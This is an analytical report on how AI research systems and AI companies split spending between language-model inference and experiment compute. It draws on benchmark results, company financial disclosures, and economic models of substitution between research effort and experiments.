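Many splits reflect a benchmark's rules more than the agent's decisions. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds five research tasks from recent conference papers. Each task keeps the paper's data, evaluation code and baseline methods but removes its new method, and agents are asked to beat the baselines. The main agent, which runs on GPT-5, may spend $10 on API calls and use one Nvidia A100 GPU for 12 hours. If it reaches both limits, inference makes up 45% of the total cost at an assumed GPU price of $1 an hour, or 29% at $2 an hour.

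The agent has separate limits on API spending and time, and it cannot exchange one for the other. It spent an average of $1.62 on the main part of a reinforcement-learning task and $9.66 on that of a task that matches images with text. An agent with $8 of API credit left over can't use it to rent a second GPU, even if it is short of time. Time was probably the tighter limit on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones. The agent's API spending on the main part of that task averaged only $2, and one run finished five of ten sub-tasks before time ran out.

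*INFERENCEBENCH*, the server-optimisation benchmark, limits only time. Each agent makes 12 two-hour attempts on an H100, three on each of four tests. At $1.99 an hour, the GPU costs $47.76 per agent. API costs for the 12 runs range from $24.01 with GPT-5.2 to $1,597.25 with Claude Opus 4.7, so inference makes up 33% to 97% of the total. The table shows five of the 15 agents, with their average speed-up over a basic server. Runs that failed or broke the rules count as no speed-up.

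| Agent's language model | API cost, 12 runs | Inference share | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $24.01 | 33% | 3.82× |
| GLM-5 | $29.60 | 38% | 6.20× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $61.79 | 56% | 6.16× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $203.22 | 81% | 8.08× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $1,597.25 | 97% | 2.25× |

Across all 15 agents, the rank correlation between API cost and speed-up is −0.04, essentially zero, so an agent's inference share does not predict how well it performs. Extra tokens could still help a given agent, because the correlation compares models that differ in ability as well as price.

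The best result, 11.53×, came from SMAC, a conventional program for tuning settings. It had the same two hours per run and used no language model, so its inference share was zero. People had already chosen the settings it could vary, which gave it a narrower problem than the agents had. Still, those settings are all in the server software's public documentation, and the agents made little use of them. The median agent run launched only one distinct set of non-default options in two hours, and 31% of runs launched none. The agents used a lot of experiment compute but ran few different experiments, because most of the GPU time went to repeated measurements, repairs and waiting.

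### What larger budgets bought

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether their agent needed more resources by giving its best run on each task another $10 and another 12 hours. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. In the ordinary runs, performance had usually levelled off after about nine hours. The test is slightly biased against finding an improvement, because the best of three runs has the least room to improve. The researchers also raised both limits together, so the test can't show whether more tokens alone or more GPU time alone would have helped.

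Two further tests on the same benchmark give better evidence about each side of the split. In one, the researchers told the agent the central idea of the missing method. If the agent had mainly lacked good ideas, this hint should have replaced a lot of expensive inference. With the hint, the agent averaged 53% of the published method's score, compared with 39% in ordinary runs. Scores rose on three of the five tasks and fell on the other two, including one where the agent produced no valid result for the main part. No hinted run matched the published method. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the idea correctly, but its code never produced the artificial training data that the method depends on. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. Extra tokens for brainstorming would then help little, although tokens for debugging,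 which also count as inference, might help more.

The other test let the agent run several experiments at once, and its average score fell to 13% of the published methods' score. In one case it started three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. More capacity for experiments helps only if the agent can manage it. The agent also repeated itself. In more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories, every method it proposed combined the same two standard techniques under a new name, so additional runs would mostly have tested the same idea again.

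Longer runs in *INFERENCEBENCH* followed a similar pattern, with no gain after two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a speed-up of 2.42× in one hour, 3.37× in two, 3.31× in four and 3.24× in eight. Sonnet 4.5 also peaked at two hours. Extending a run from two hours to eight adds about $12 of GPU time, plus tokens, since a script restarts the agent whenever it stops early. *INFERENCEBENCH* attributes the decline partly to a higher rate of failed or invalid servers at the end of long runs, as agents had more time to break something that worked.

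Changing the instructions improved results far more than changing the budget. The researchers told Opus 4.7 to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With the same two-hour limit, its average speed-up rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, and its valid runs rose from 5 to 11 out of 12. GPT-5.4, which already produced 10 valid runs, improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. When an agent is as unreliable as Opus 4.7 was under the original prompt, the measured return on extra spending reflects poor working habits more than the value of tokens or GPU time.

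Yamada and colleagues varied the number of nodes in The AI Scientist's search tree and found that larger searches produced higher-scoring papers. More nodes mean more spending on both inference and experiments. Writing and reviewing a paper costs roughly the same whatever the size of the search, so the inference share probably falls slightly as nodes increase. The result is evidence that a larger total budget helps, but it doesn't show much about how to divide it.

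The scores come from the team's own automated reviewer. Its decisions agree with those of conferences about as well as human reviewers' do, but it would accept 45% to 52% of the papers that conferences rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. A larger search would also produce papers that look more complete, which may partly explain the higher scores.

### Stronger models and cheaper models

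Yamada and colleagues also ran the system with many different language models and found that newer ones wrote better papers, again according to the automated reviewer (*p* < 0.00001 for the correlation with release date). This comparison comes closer to changing only the inference side, but release date does not measure spending, because a new model can cost less than an old one. A better model may also use more GPU time if more of its programs run successfully.

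*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tests AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, has a cleaner comparison. On a problem about how strongly a function must overlap with a shifted copy of its own mirror image, the researchers ran 20 searches with a strong model and 50 with a cheap one. The cheap model cost about 1/15 as much per input token and 1/30 as much per output token, but needed about twice as many calls. Its token bill was therefore 7% to 13% of the strong model's, and beating the best published result cost a few dollars.

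Twice as many calls also means twice as many evaluations, so the cheaper model shifts spending towards experiments. Whether it saves money overall depends on what an evaluation costs. If a call to the strong model costs *g*, an evaluation costs *e*, and the cheap model needs *m* times as many calls at 1/*k* of the price, the cheap model has the lower total cost when

*e*/*g* < (1 − *m*/*k*) ÷ (*m* − 1)

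The table applies this to price ratios of 15 and 30.

| Calls needed by the cheap model | It saves money if an evaluation costs less than | Equivalent inference share with the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 87–93% of a strong-model call | above 52–54% |
| 5 times as many | 17–21% | above 83–86% |
| 10 times as many | 4–7% | above 93–96% |

In a typical search of this kind, an evaluation might run for 100 seconds on one core, which costs 0.14 cents at 5 cents an hour. A call to a strong model costs 40 times as much, at 5.6 cents (the earlier estimate for GPT-5.6 Terra), so the cheap model would cost less even if it needed ten times as many calls. When each evaluation trains a network for hours, the strong model's tokens are a minor expense, and halving the number of candidates would save far more than they cost.

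The calculation assumes that the cheap model eventually succeeds. On a harder problem, finding small sets of points with a special geometric property, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The researchers also report that the ratio of calls tends to be larger on difficult problems. Yet searches that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than searches that occasionally called a cheaper one, possibly because a weaker model suggests different kinds of ideas.

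The same team tested parallel searches with 2 to 20 processor threads. Searches with more threads beat the published result sooner but used more language-model calls in total. Evaluation time grows in proportion to those calls, so adding threads speeds up the search without changing the split between inference and experiments.

Another design choice did shift the split toward experiments. AlphaEvolve could ask the language model for a program that builds a mathematical object directly, which takes almost no time to score. The team usually asked instead for a program that searches for a good object, and gave each program a fixed time to run. One call could then lead to a search through millions of objects. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports much better results from this approach, but doesn't include a controlled comparison of cost. If the extra processor time costs a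 fraction of a cent per call, as in the example above, the marginal return on it must have been very high. Part of the benefit may come from the change of task, though, because language models may be better at writing search procedures than at writing down solutions.

### Is evolutionary search worth its tokens?

Researchers usually compare evolutionary searches by the number of candidates each one generates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this hides large differences in cost. They analysed 600 logged runs, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks. Every run used GPT-5 mini and lasted 200 rounds. A candidate took between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. On one task, the method with the highest token use per candidate used 1.9 times as many as the method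 with the lowest.

The gap is wider between evolution and independent sampling, where the model writes every program from the task description alone. An independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, because the prompt contains no previous programs. Evolution used 5.7 times as many tokens per candidate on average. Oved and colleagues therefore gave both approaches the same number of tokens, which let sampling make many more attempts. Evolution's best score was then ahead by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and slightly behind on one. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three, all of them versions of a geometric problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle.

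Equal token budgets explain only a small part of this result. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution already led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations, and matching the budgets reduced its average lead only from 9% to 7%. The largest correction came from checking the winning programs. In one search, evolution appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five at scheduling 300 database transactions, but its best program had scheduled only three of them. Excluding such programs reduced the lead to 2%.

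The size of evolution's advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks, evolution led by 30% on average at equal token budgets, and by more than 50% on one task where it had shown almost no benefit with GPT-5 mini. The GPT-5 mini comparison covers only about the first fifth of the evolutionary runs, because the researchers had only 8,000 independent samples per task. Evolution was still improving at that point while sampling had nearly stopped improving, so the reported margins are minimums. The last doubling of the number of samples did not improve the best score on circle packing and improved it by at most 3.6% on the other tasks.

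Token budgets don't include the cost of evaluating programs. At equal token budgets, sampling produces 5.7 times as many programs to run, so it uses far more experiment compute. The table shows how this affects total cost if every program costs the same to evaluate.

| Cost of one evaluation, relative to the tokens for one evolved candidate | Inference share, evolution | Inference share, sampling | Total cost of sampling relative to evolution |
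|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 91% | 64% | 1.4 times |
| 100% | 50% | 15% | 3.4 times |
| 1,000% | 9% | 2% | 5.3 times |

Tokens are a fair measure of cost when evaluations are almost free, and in that case the small margins in this study undermine many claims that evolution is an efficient way to search. If each evaluation trains a network, the number of candidates is a better measure, and evolution looks stronger than a token-matched comparison suggests. A claim of efficiency therefore needs to include the costs of both inference and experiments, but FrugalEvo's savings, for example, count only API spending.

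The two comparisons also give some idea of the marginal return on inference. When the number of candidates is matched, experiment compute is roughly equal and evolution uses 5.7 times as much inference, for an average gain of 9% with GPT-5 mini. Most of that gain comes from the one geometric problem. Evolution uses its extra tokens to read and revise earlier programs, so the gain reflects that search method rather than the effect of extra tokens in general.

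### An experiment with a fixed total cost

A direct test would give a system a single dollar budget for both tokens and GPU time. With $100 per run, for example, researchers could reserve 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for inference and compare the results. Some existing work fixes only one of these two expenses. Oved and colleagues describe a study by Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada that held the token budget constant and found, on the one task it covered, that longer reasoning about each candidate worked better than generating more candidates. Longer reasoning also means fewer evaluations, so it should have lowered the total cost as well.

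A fair comparison of splits would need a system adapted to use its money well at each one. An agent with 90% of its budget for inference might review its plans several times or screen out weak candidates before testing them, while one with 10% might leave most of the work to a conventional tuning program such as SMAC. Running the same agent with different limits would only show which split suits its current design.

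Such a test would also need many runs, because results vary widely. In *ResearchGym*, scores on the main part of a task had an average standard deviation of about 0.35, where 1 means matching the published method. Researchers would need about 190 runs of each split to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two splits at the 5% significance level. A run that uses the benchmark's full limits costs $22 with the A100 at $1 an hour, so testing five splits on a single task would cost about $21,000. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 48 runs per split and cost about $5,300.

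## How do AI companies divide their research compute?

AI companies' accounts show roughly how much compute goes to research and development (R&D) and how much to customers, but the public figures do not separate out the cost of running agents on a company's own research. For Anthropic in August 2026, a rough estimate of that cost is about 4% of combined spending on agents and experiments, but the true share could be below 1% or well above 10%.

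Below, *serving* means running models for customers, which companies call "inference" in their accounts. It is different from researcher inference. *R&D compute* covers training, experiments and any agents that work on research.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute and money behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, or 74% of the total, and $1.8 billion on serving. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so these figures are cloud bills, not the cost of building data centres.

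The $5 billion combines a reported $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts, with $1 billion charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which implies that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute that year. A three-year schedule would imply $3 billion and raise total R&D compute to $6 billion. Epoch AI adds training and research together because it doesn't know how OpenAI separates them.

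These numbers come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI considers the totals plausible because OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and reportedly made a large loss. The serving figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute went to the final training runs behind released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs made up 9.6% of the company's R&D compute in this period, or about $480 million. The largest was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, while the low values give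 $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion.

The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Producing synthetic data requires a lot of inference, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Neither is researcher inference, because the model is producing training material or being trained. A company could therefore use much of its R&D compute for inference without running any research agents.

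### Later years and other companies

The table adds Epoch AI's figures for later years and other companies, and an estimate for Anthropic from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
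| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | At least 66% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which bases it on reported figures. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Half of that, a little over $8 billion, would go to R&D, which is close to the $9 billion projection that Epoch AI cites for that year. OpenAI's leaked accounts offer a looser check on the $17 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, they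 show costs of $34 billion in 2025, with close to half paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

Anthropic's 2025 figures are also second-hand. Epoch AI took them from a press report of the company's projections near the end of the year, and describes its estimates for Anthropic as somewhat speculative. The figures total $6.8 billion. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found $7.3 billion of computing costs for the year in Anthropic's draft prospectus, so the press figures were about 7% too low or left something out.

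The 2026 figures have a better source because Anthropic disclosed its total compute cost and the cost of serving customers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Tom's Hardware estimated R&D's share by subtracting the cost of serving customers and an upper estimate for free users from the $8.95 billion total. The remainder includes any use of Claude inside the company, by researchers or other staff. By this method, R&D's share was about half in the first six months of 2025. It then rose while Anthropic had more demand from customers than it could serve. The company manages its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides to divide them.

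The available estimate for Google covers only total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The 90% interval for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

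MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their R&D shares are high because they spent little on serving models to users. Denain and Wu used the filings to ask whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. If they can, they would be expected to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share was larger, at 22.6%, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's, at 12.3%.

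MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the total still includes research on those models. The evidence on copying is therefore weak, but at all three companies most R&D compute went to something other than final runs. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

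### What do 30,000 agents cost?

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it uses AI in its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is nearly six agents for each of the company's employees, who numbered about 5,300 at the end of September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

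If 30,000 is the average over day and night, the agents worked for 22.3 million hours in August (30,000 × 24 × 31). The missing quantity is the cost of an agent-hour. Three sources suggest very different values at list prices:

- Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent-hour. If each decision was one call that read 100,000 cached tokens and wrote 1,000, it cost 7.5 cents at the Opus prices used earlier, which makes $3.40 an hour.
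- gentic.news reports that Claude agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 on a safety research project at Anthropic, or $22.50 an hour. It is unclear whether the $18,000 also paid for experiments. If it did, the tokens cost less than this.
- In *INFERENCEBENCH*, the server-optimisation benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1,597 for 24 hours of work, or $67 an hour.

The estimate values the tokens Anthropic uses internally at 15% of their list price, because the company's serving costs were 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

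Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $3.3 billion a month. If 66% of that went to R&D, as in the first half of the year, R&D received about $2.2 billion a month. If 10% of the R&D share went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, about $2.0 billion a month was left for agents and experiments together.

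| Basis for the hourly price | List price per agent-hour | August bill at list price | August bill at 15% of list | Inference share at cost | Inference share with tokens at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of decisions | $3.40 | $75 million | $11 million | 0.6% | 4% |
| Safety research project | $22.50 | $502 million | $75 million | 4% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 in *INFERENCEBENCH* | $67 | $1.5 billion | $224 million | 11% | 46% |

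In the middle case, Anthropic spent about $75 million on running agents in August and $1.9 billion on experiments. The last column uses the token prices an outside customer would pay, as for the public systems.

Several of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If 30,000 agents ran during working hours but few ran at night, their bill could be a third as large. Agents on other internal platforms would add to the bill. Some of the 30,000 agents were doing engineering that may have little to do with research. The 15% is an average over everything Anthropic sells, including subscriptions, and an unreleased model may cost more to run than the ones on sale. In 2025, Anthropic's reported serving costs were 60% of revenue. At that ratio, the middle estimate would be 15% and the highest 45%.

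The $1.9 billion for experiments is what remains after the other deductions, so it includes synthetic data and any use of Claude by staff outside research. If these two uses accounted for half of the $2.0 billion, the middle estimate for inference would double to about 8%.

The estimate can also be checked using hardware instead of token prices. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at once. Anthropic had roughly 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, judging from Epoch AI's figures for individual companies and Epoch AI's rough guess that Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory together used about 15%. Seven per cent of the chips shipped through 2027 could run 2.3 to 12 million agents. If Anthropic had a third of that capacity in August 2026, which is a guess, 30,000 agents would have occupied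 0.8% to 4% of its chips, or about 1% to 7% of the chips it used for agents and experiments.

Anthropic's figures also imply an upper limit on the share of its AI R&D compute that goes to "AI-driven" R&D. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of all AI R&D compute and about 12% of the AI-driven part. If the AI-driven part is a fraction *f* of the whole, AI-driven safety work used 0.12 × *f* of all AI R&D compute. This can't exceed the 6% that all safety work used, so *f* is at most about one half. The limit is loose, and AI-driven R&D may include both the agents and the experiments they run. Anthropic calls the safety percentages conservative estimates, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A better estimate of the inference share would need the dollar value of AI-driven R&D compute, split between running the agents and running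 their experiments.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments once it had automated much of its research. Inference would then account for 13% to 22% of the compute used for the two combined, three to six times the middle estimate for Anthropic. The forecast also allocates 20% of all compute to synthetic data, which the estimate for Anthropic counts with experiments. Counting it the same way here lowers the forecast inference share to between 8% and 15%.

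### Why company ratios differ from public ones

Part of the gap is the difference between list price and cost. In the middle case, with the same agents and experiments, the inference share is 21% if tokens are priced at list price and 4% if they are priced at cost. Cost is the better measure for a company that uses one pool of chips for everything, because an hour on a chip is worth the same whether an agent or an experiment uses it. Anthropic could have sold more of its capacity to customers, so each chip-hour it kept was worth well over what it cost. This is equally true for agents and experiments, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

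Companies also still employ people to do some of the reasoning, and that spending is counted as salaries. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of the R&D work in August, and people did or closely directed much of the rest. In a system like AlphaLab, nearly all of the spending on reasoning goes to language-model tokens.

Salaries are large enough to affect the split between spending on thinking and spending on experiments. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, while MiniMax spent $48 million and $142 million in the first nine months of the year. If all the staff were researchers and their pay counted as spending on thinking, thinking would make up 28% of the combined total at Z.ai and 25% at MiniMax. The real shares are lower because both companies also employ people for other work. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's 2025 staff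 pay from its other expenses, and the two together came to $2.9 billion. The middle estimate for Anthropic's agents is $75 million a month, or $0.9 billion a year.

The size of the experiments probably matters most. Public systems mostly train small models, but a company needs to know whether an idea will work in its next large model. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, GPT-4.5's final training run took between 86 and 396 million GPU-hours. A trial at 1% of the lower figure would use 864,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.7 million at the standard rate, whereas ASI-Arch's entire search took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

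Even if an agent spent $10,000 on planning, coding and analysing the $1.7 million trial, far more than AlphaLab's $3 per experiment, inference would be only 0.6% of the cost. Companies also run many small experiments, which may divide their costs between inference and running the experiment much as AlphaLab's do. But a few trials near frontier scale can cost more than thousands of small ones combined.

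## How does the best split depend on prices and on substitution?

When AI researchers become cheaper to run, the best share of compute to give them rises if the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it equals 1. This elasticity measures how easily research effort can replace experiments. Published estimates for AI research include values above and below 1.

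### The allocation problem

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of research compute, K. It uses K_res for experiments and K_inf for running AI researchers, so K = K_res + K_inf. One AI researcher takes c units of compute, so the company can run L = K_inf/c of them.

Whitfill and Wu use the same c in their model of AI research, but they hold both kinds of compute fixed and ask how fast algorithms then improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later economic model, leaves the division of compute among all its research roles to future work. The calculation below adds that choice to Whitfill and Wu's production function, a formula for the research effort F that each combination of experiments and researchers yields:

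F = [a × K_res^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of experiments relative to researchers. When σ = 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is between 0 and 1, they are complements, so extra researchers soon run short of experiments to learn from. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough good thinking can make up for missing experiments. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K_res^a × L^(1−a).

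The best split is the one where another unit of compute adds the same research effort on either side. If experiments added more, the company should move compute towards them. A unit of compute pays for 1/c researchers, so the condition is

a × K_res^(−1/σ) = (1 − a) × L^(−1/σ) ÷ c

Solving for the ratio of experiments to researchers gives K_res/L = (a × c/(1 − a))^σ. Replacing L with K_inf/c then gives the best split:

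K_res/K_inf = (a/(1 − a))^σ × c^(σ−1)

In this model the best split does not depend on total compute, K, so a company with ten times as many chips should divide them in the same proportions. The compute needed to run a researcher, c, affects the split in two opposing ways, which cancel only at σ = 1. When c falls, the same compute runs more researchers, which favours giving them a larger share. But the company also needs less compute to run the researchers it already has, which favours a smaller share.

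### If AI researchers become ten times cheaper

If a company's best split divides its compute equally between experiments and inference, a tenfold fall in c multiplies the best ratio of experiments to inference by 10^(1−σ). The table gives the new best split for three values of σ.

| σ | Inference share before | Inference share after | AI researchers | Experiment compute | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
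| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 4.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10 times | unchanged | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 18 times | 0.18 times | 5.5 times |

All three companies start with the same 50:50 split, so an observer cannot tell from it whether the inference share will halve or nearly double after the price fall. Extrapolating from today's ratio therefore requires knowing σ. At either σ = 0.5 or σ = 2, a company that kept its 50:50 split after the price fall would get about 21% less research effort than it would with the best split.

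A tenfold fall could happen quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure is in dollars, whereas c is in units of compute, so part of the fall may come from cheaper chips, which also make experiments cheaper.

For an outside customer, who buys tokens from one company and rents GPUs from another, c is the price of an AI researcher's time divided by the price of a GPU-hour. If the customer pays Amazon's price of $6.88 per GPU-hour instead of $2, a 50% inference share falls to 23% for a system that cannot change its methods (σ = 0). For a system that can adjust its methods, the share should be 35% at σ = 0.5, 50% at σ = 1 and 77% at σ = 2.

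If each experiment takes e units of compute, c/e replaces c in the formula, so making experiments ten times larger has the same effect on the best split as making researchers ten times cheaper. An algorithm that halves the cost of both researchers and experiments does not change the best split.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company does its research at the lowest possible cost. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company should use more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of that response. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises by 2%, σ is 2.

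They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they took the cloud rental rate of the chips each company was probably using.

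Using raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation-based version. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. In this model, that happens only if compute and labour are substitutes.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company could run near the size of its largest models. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which in this version implies that experiments and labour are complements. The estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from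 zero.

Applied to a company with a 50:50 split, these estimates point in opposite directions.

| Version | Estimate of σ | Inference share after a tenfold fall in c |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, main estimate | 2.58 | 97% |
| Raw compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 75% |
| Raw compute, different method for compute prices | 0.89 | 44% |
| Near-frontier experiments, main estimate | −0.10 (treated as 0) | 9% |

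The raw-compute version is weaker evidence for substitution than the 2.58 estimate suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but changing how they calculated the price of compute gave an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies mild complements instead of substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value there could also be below 1. For the near-frontier version, all the reported checks gave estimates close to zero or below it.

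That consistency may be partly due to how Whitfill and Wu built the data. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The near-frontier version controls for training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of σ comes entirely from how headcount moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio of research to training compute changed a lot over time, this version "could be badly wrong", because it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

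The one-third figure is doubtful. It matches the research compute that OpenAI charged to its 2024 accounts, but Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of R&D compute, which would make experiments roughly nine times as large as final runs instead of a third as large. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

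Whitfill and Wu measured substitution between compute and human employees, and they assumed that AI systems contributed nothing to research before 2025. Their σ applies to the split between inference and experiments only if AI researchers are interchangeable with human ones.

### Davidson and Epoch AI on compute bottlenecks

σ also matters for a larger dispute, over whether AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. When σ is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed, there is a ceiling on research effort that no number of researchers can raise. Epoch AI used this to argue that such an acceleration would soon run out of compute. It had no estimate for AI research, so it cited a study of American manufacturing that put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, it argued, the acceleration would end before algorithms had become even ten times more efficient.

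Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on the subject, replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He uses ρ instead of σ and starts from equal weights on compute and labour. Under these assumptions, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today. That limit is 32 times at ρ = −0.2, which he rounds to 30, and about six times at ρ = −0.4, which is close to the manufacturing estimate.

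Davidson thinks ceilings that low are implausible. He was told that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and he thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. His main reasons follow.

- Studies of other industries usually look at short periods and at changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. Over longer periods firms reorganise around whatever is abundant, and fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks.
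- Those studies measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher from the level of the median employee to that of the best would make progress six times as fast.
- Progress could follow whichever route needs the least compute, including the cheaper and smaller experiments described in Forethought's report.

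Davidson also uses the ceiling to limit the plausible values of ρ. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he judges a ceiling below ten implausible, which rules out any ρ below about −0.3. This is the weakest part of the case because, as he acknowledges, a sceptic who expects a low ceiling can reject that judgement and keep the lower ρ.

A sceptic can accept that small experiments get cheaper but argue that only near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the largest models, matter. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against σ near zero, where fewer experiments would mean less progress whatever else changed. It is weaker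 against a value like 0.7, because AI companies were also hiring quickly, and the extra researchers could have made up for part of the loss.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, provides evidence on the other side. The team reviewed past algorithmic advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If future advances are similar, researchers cannot replace large experiments with small ones just by thinking harder.

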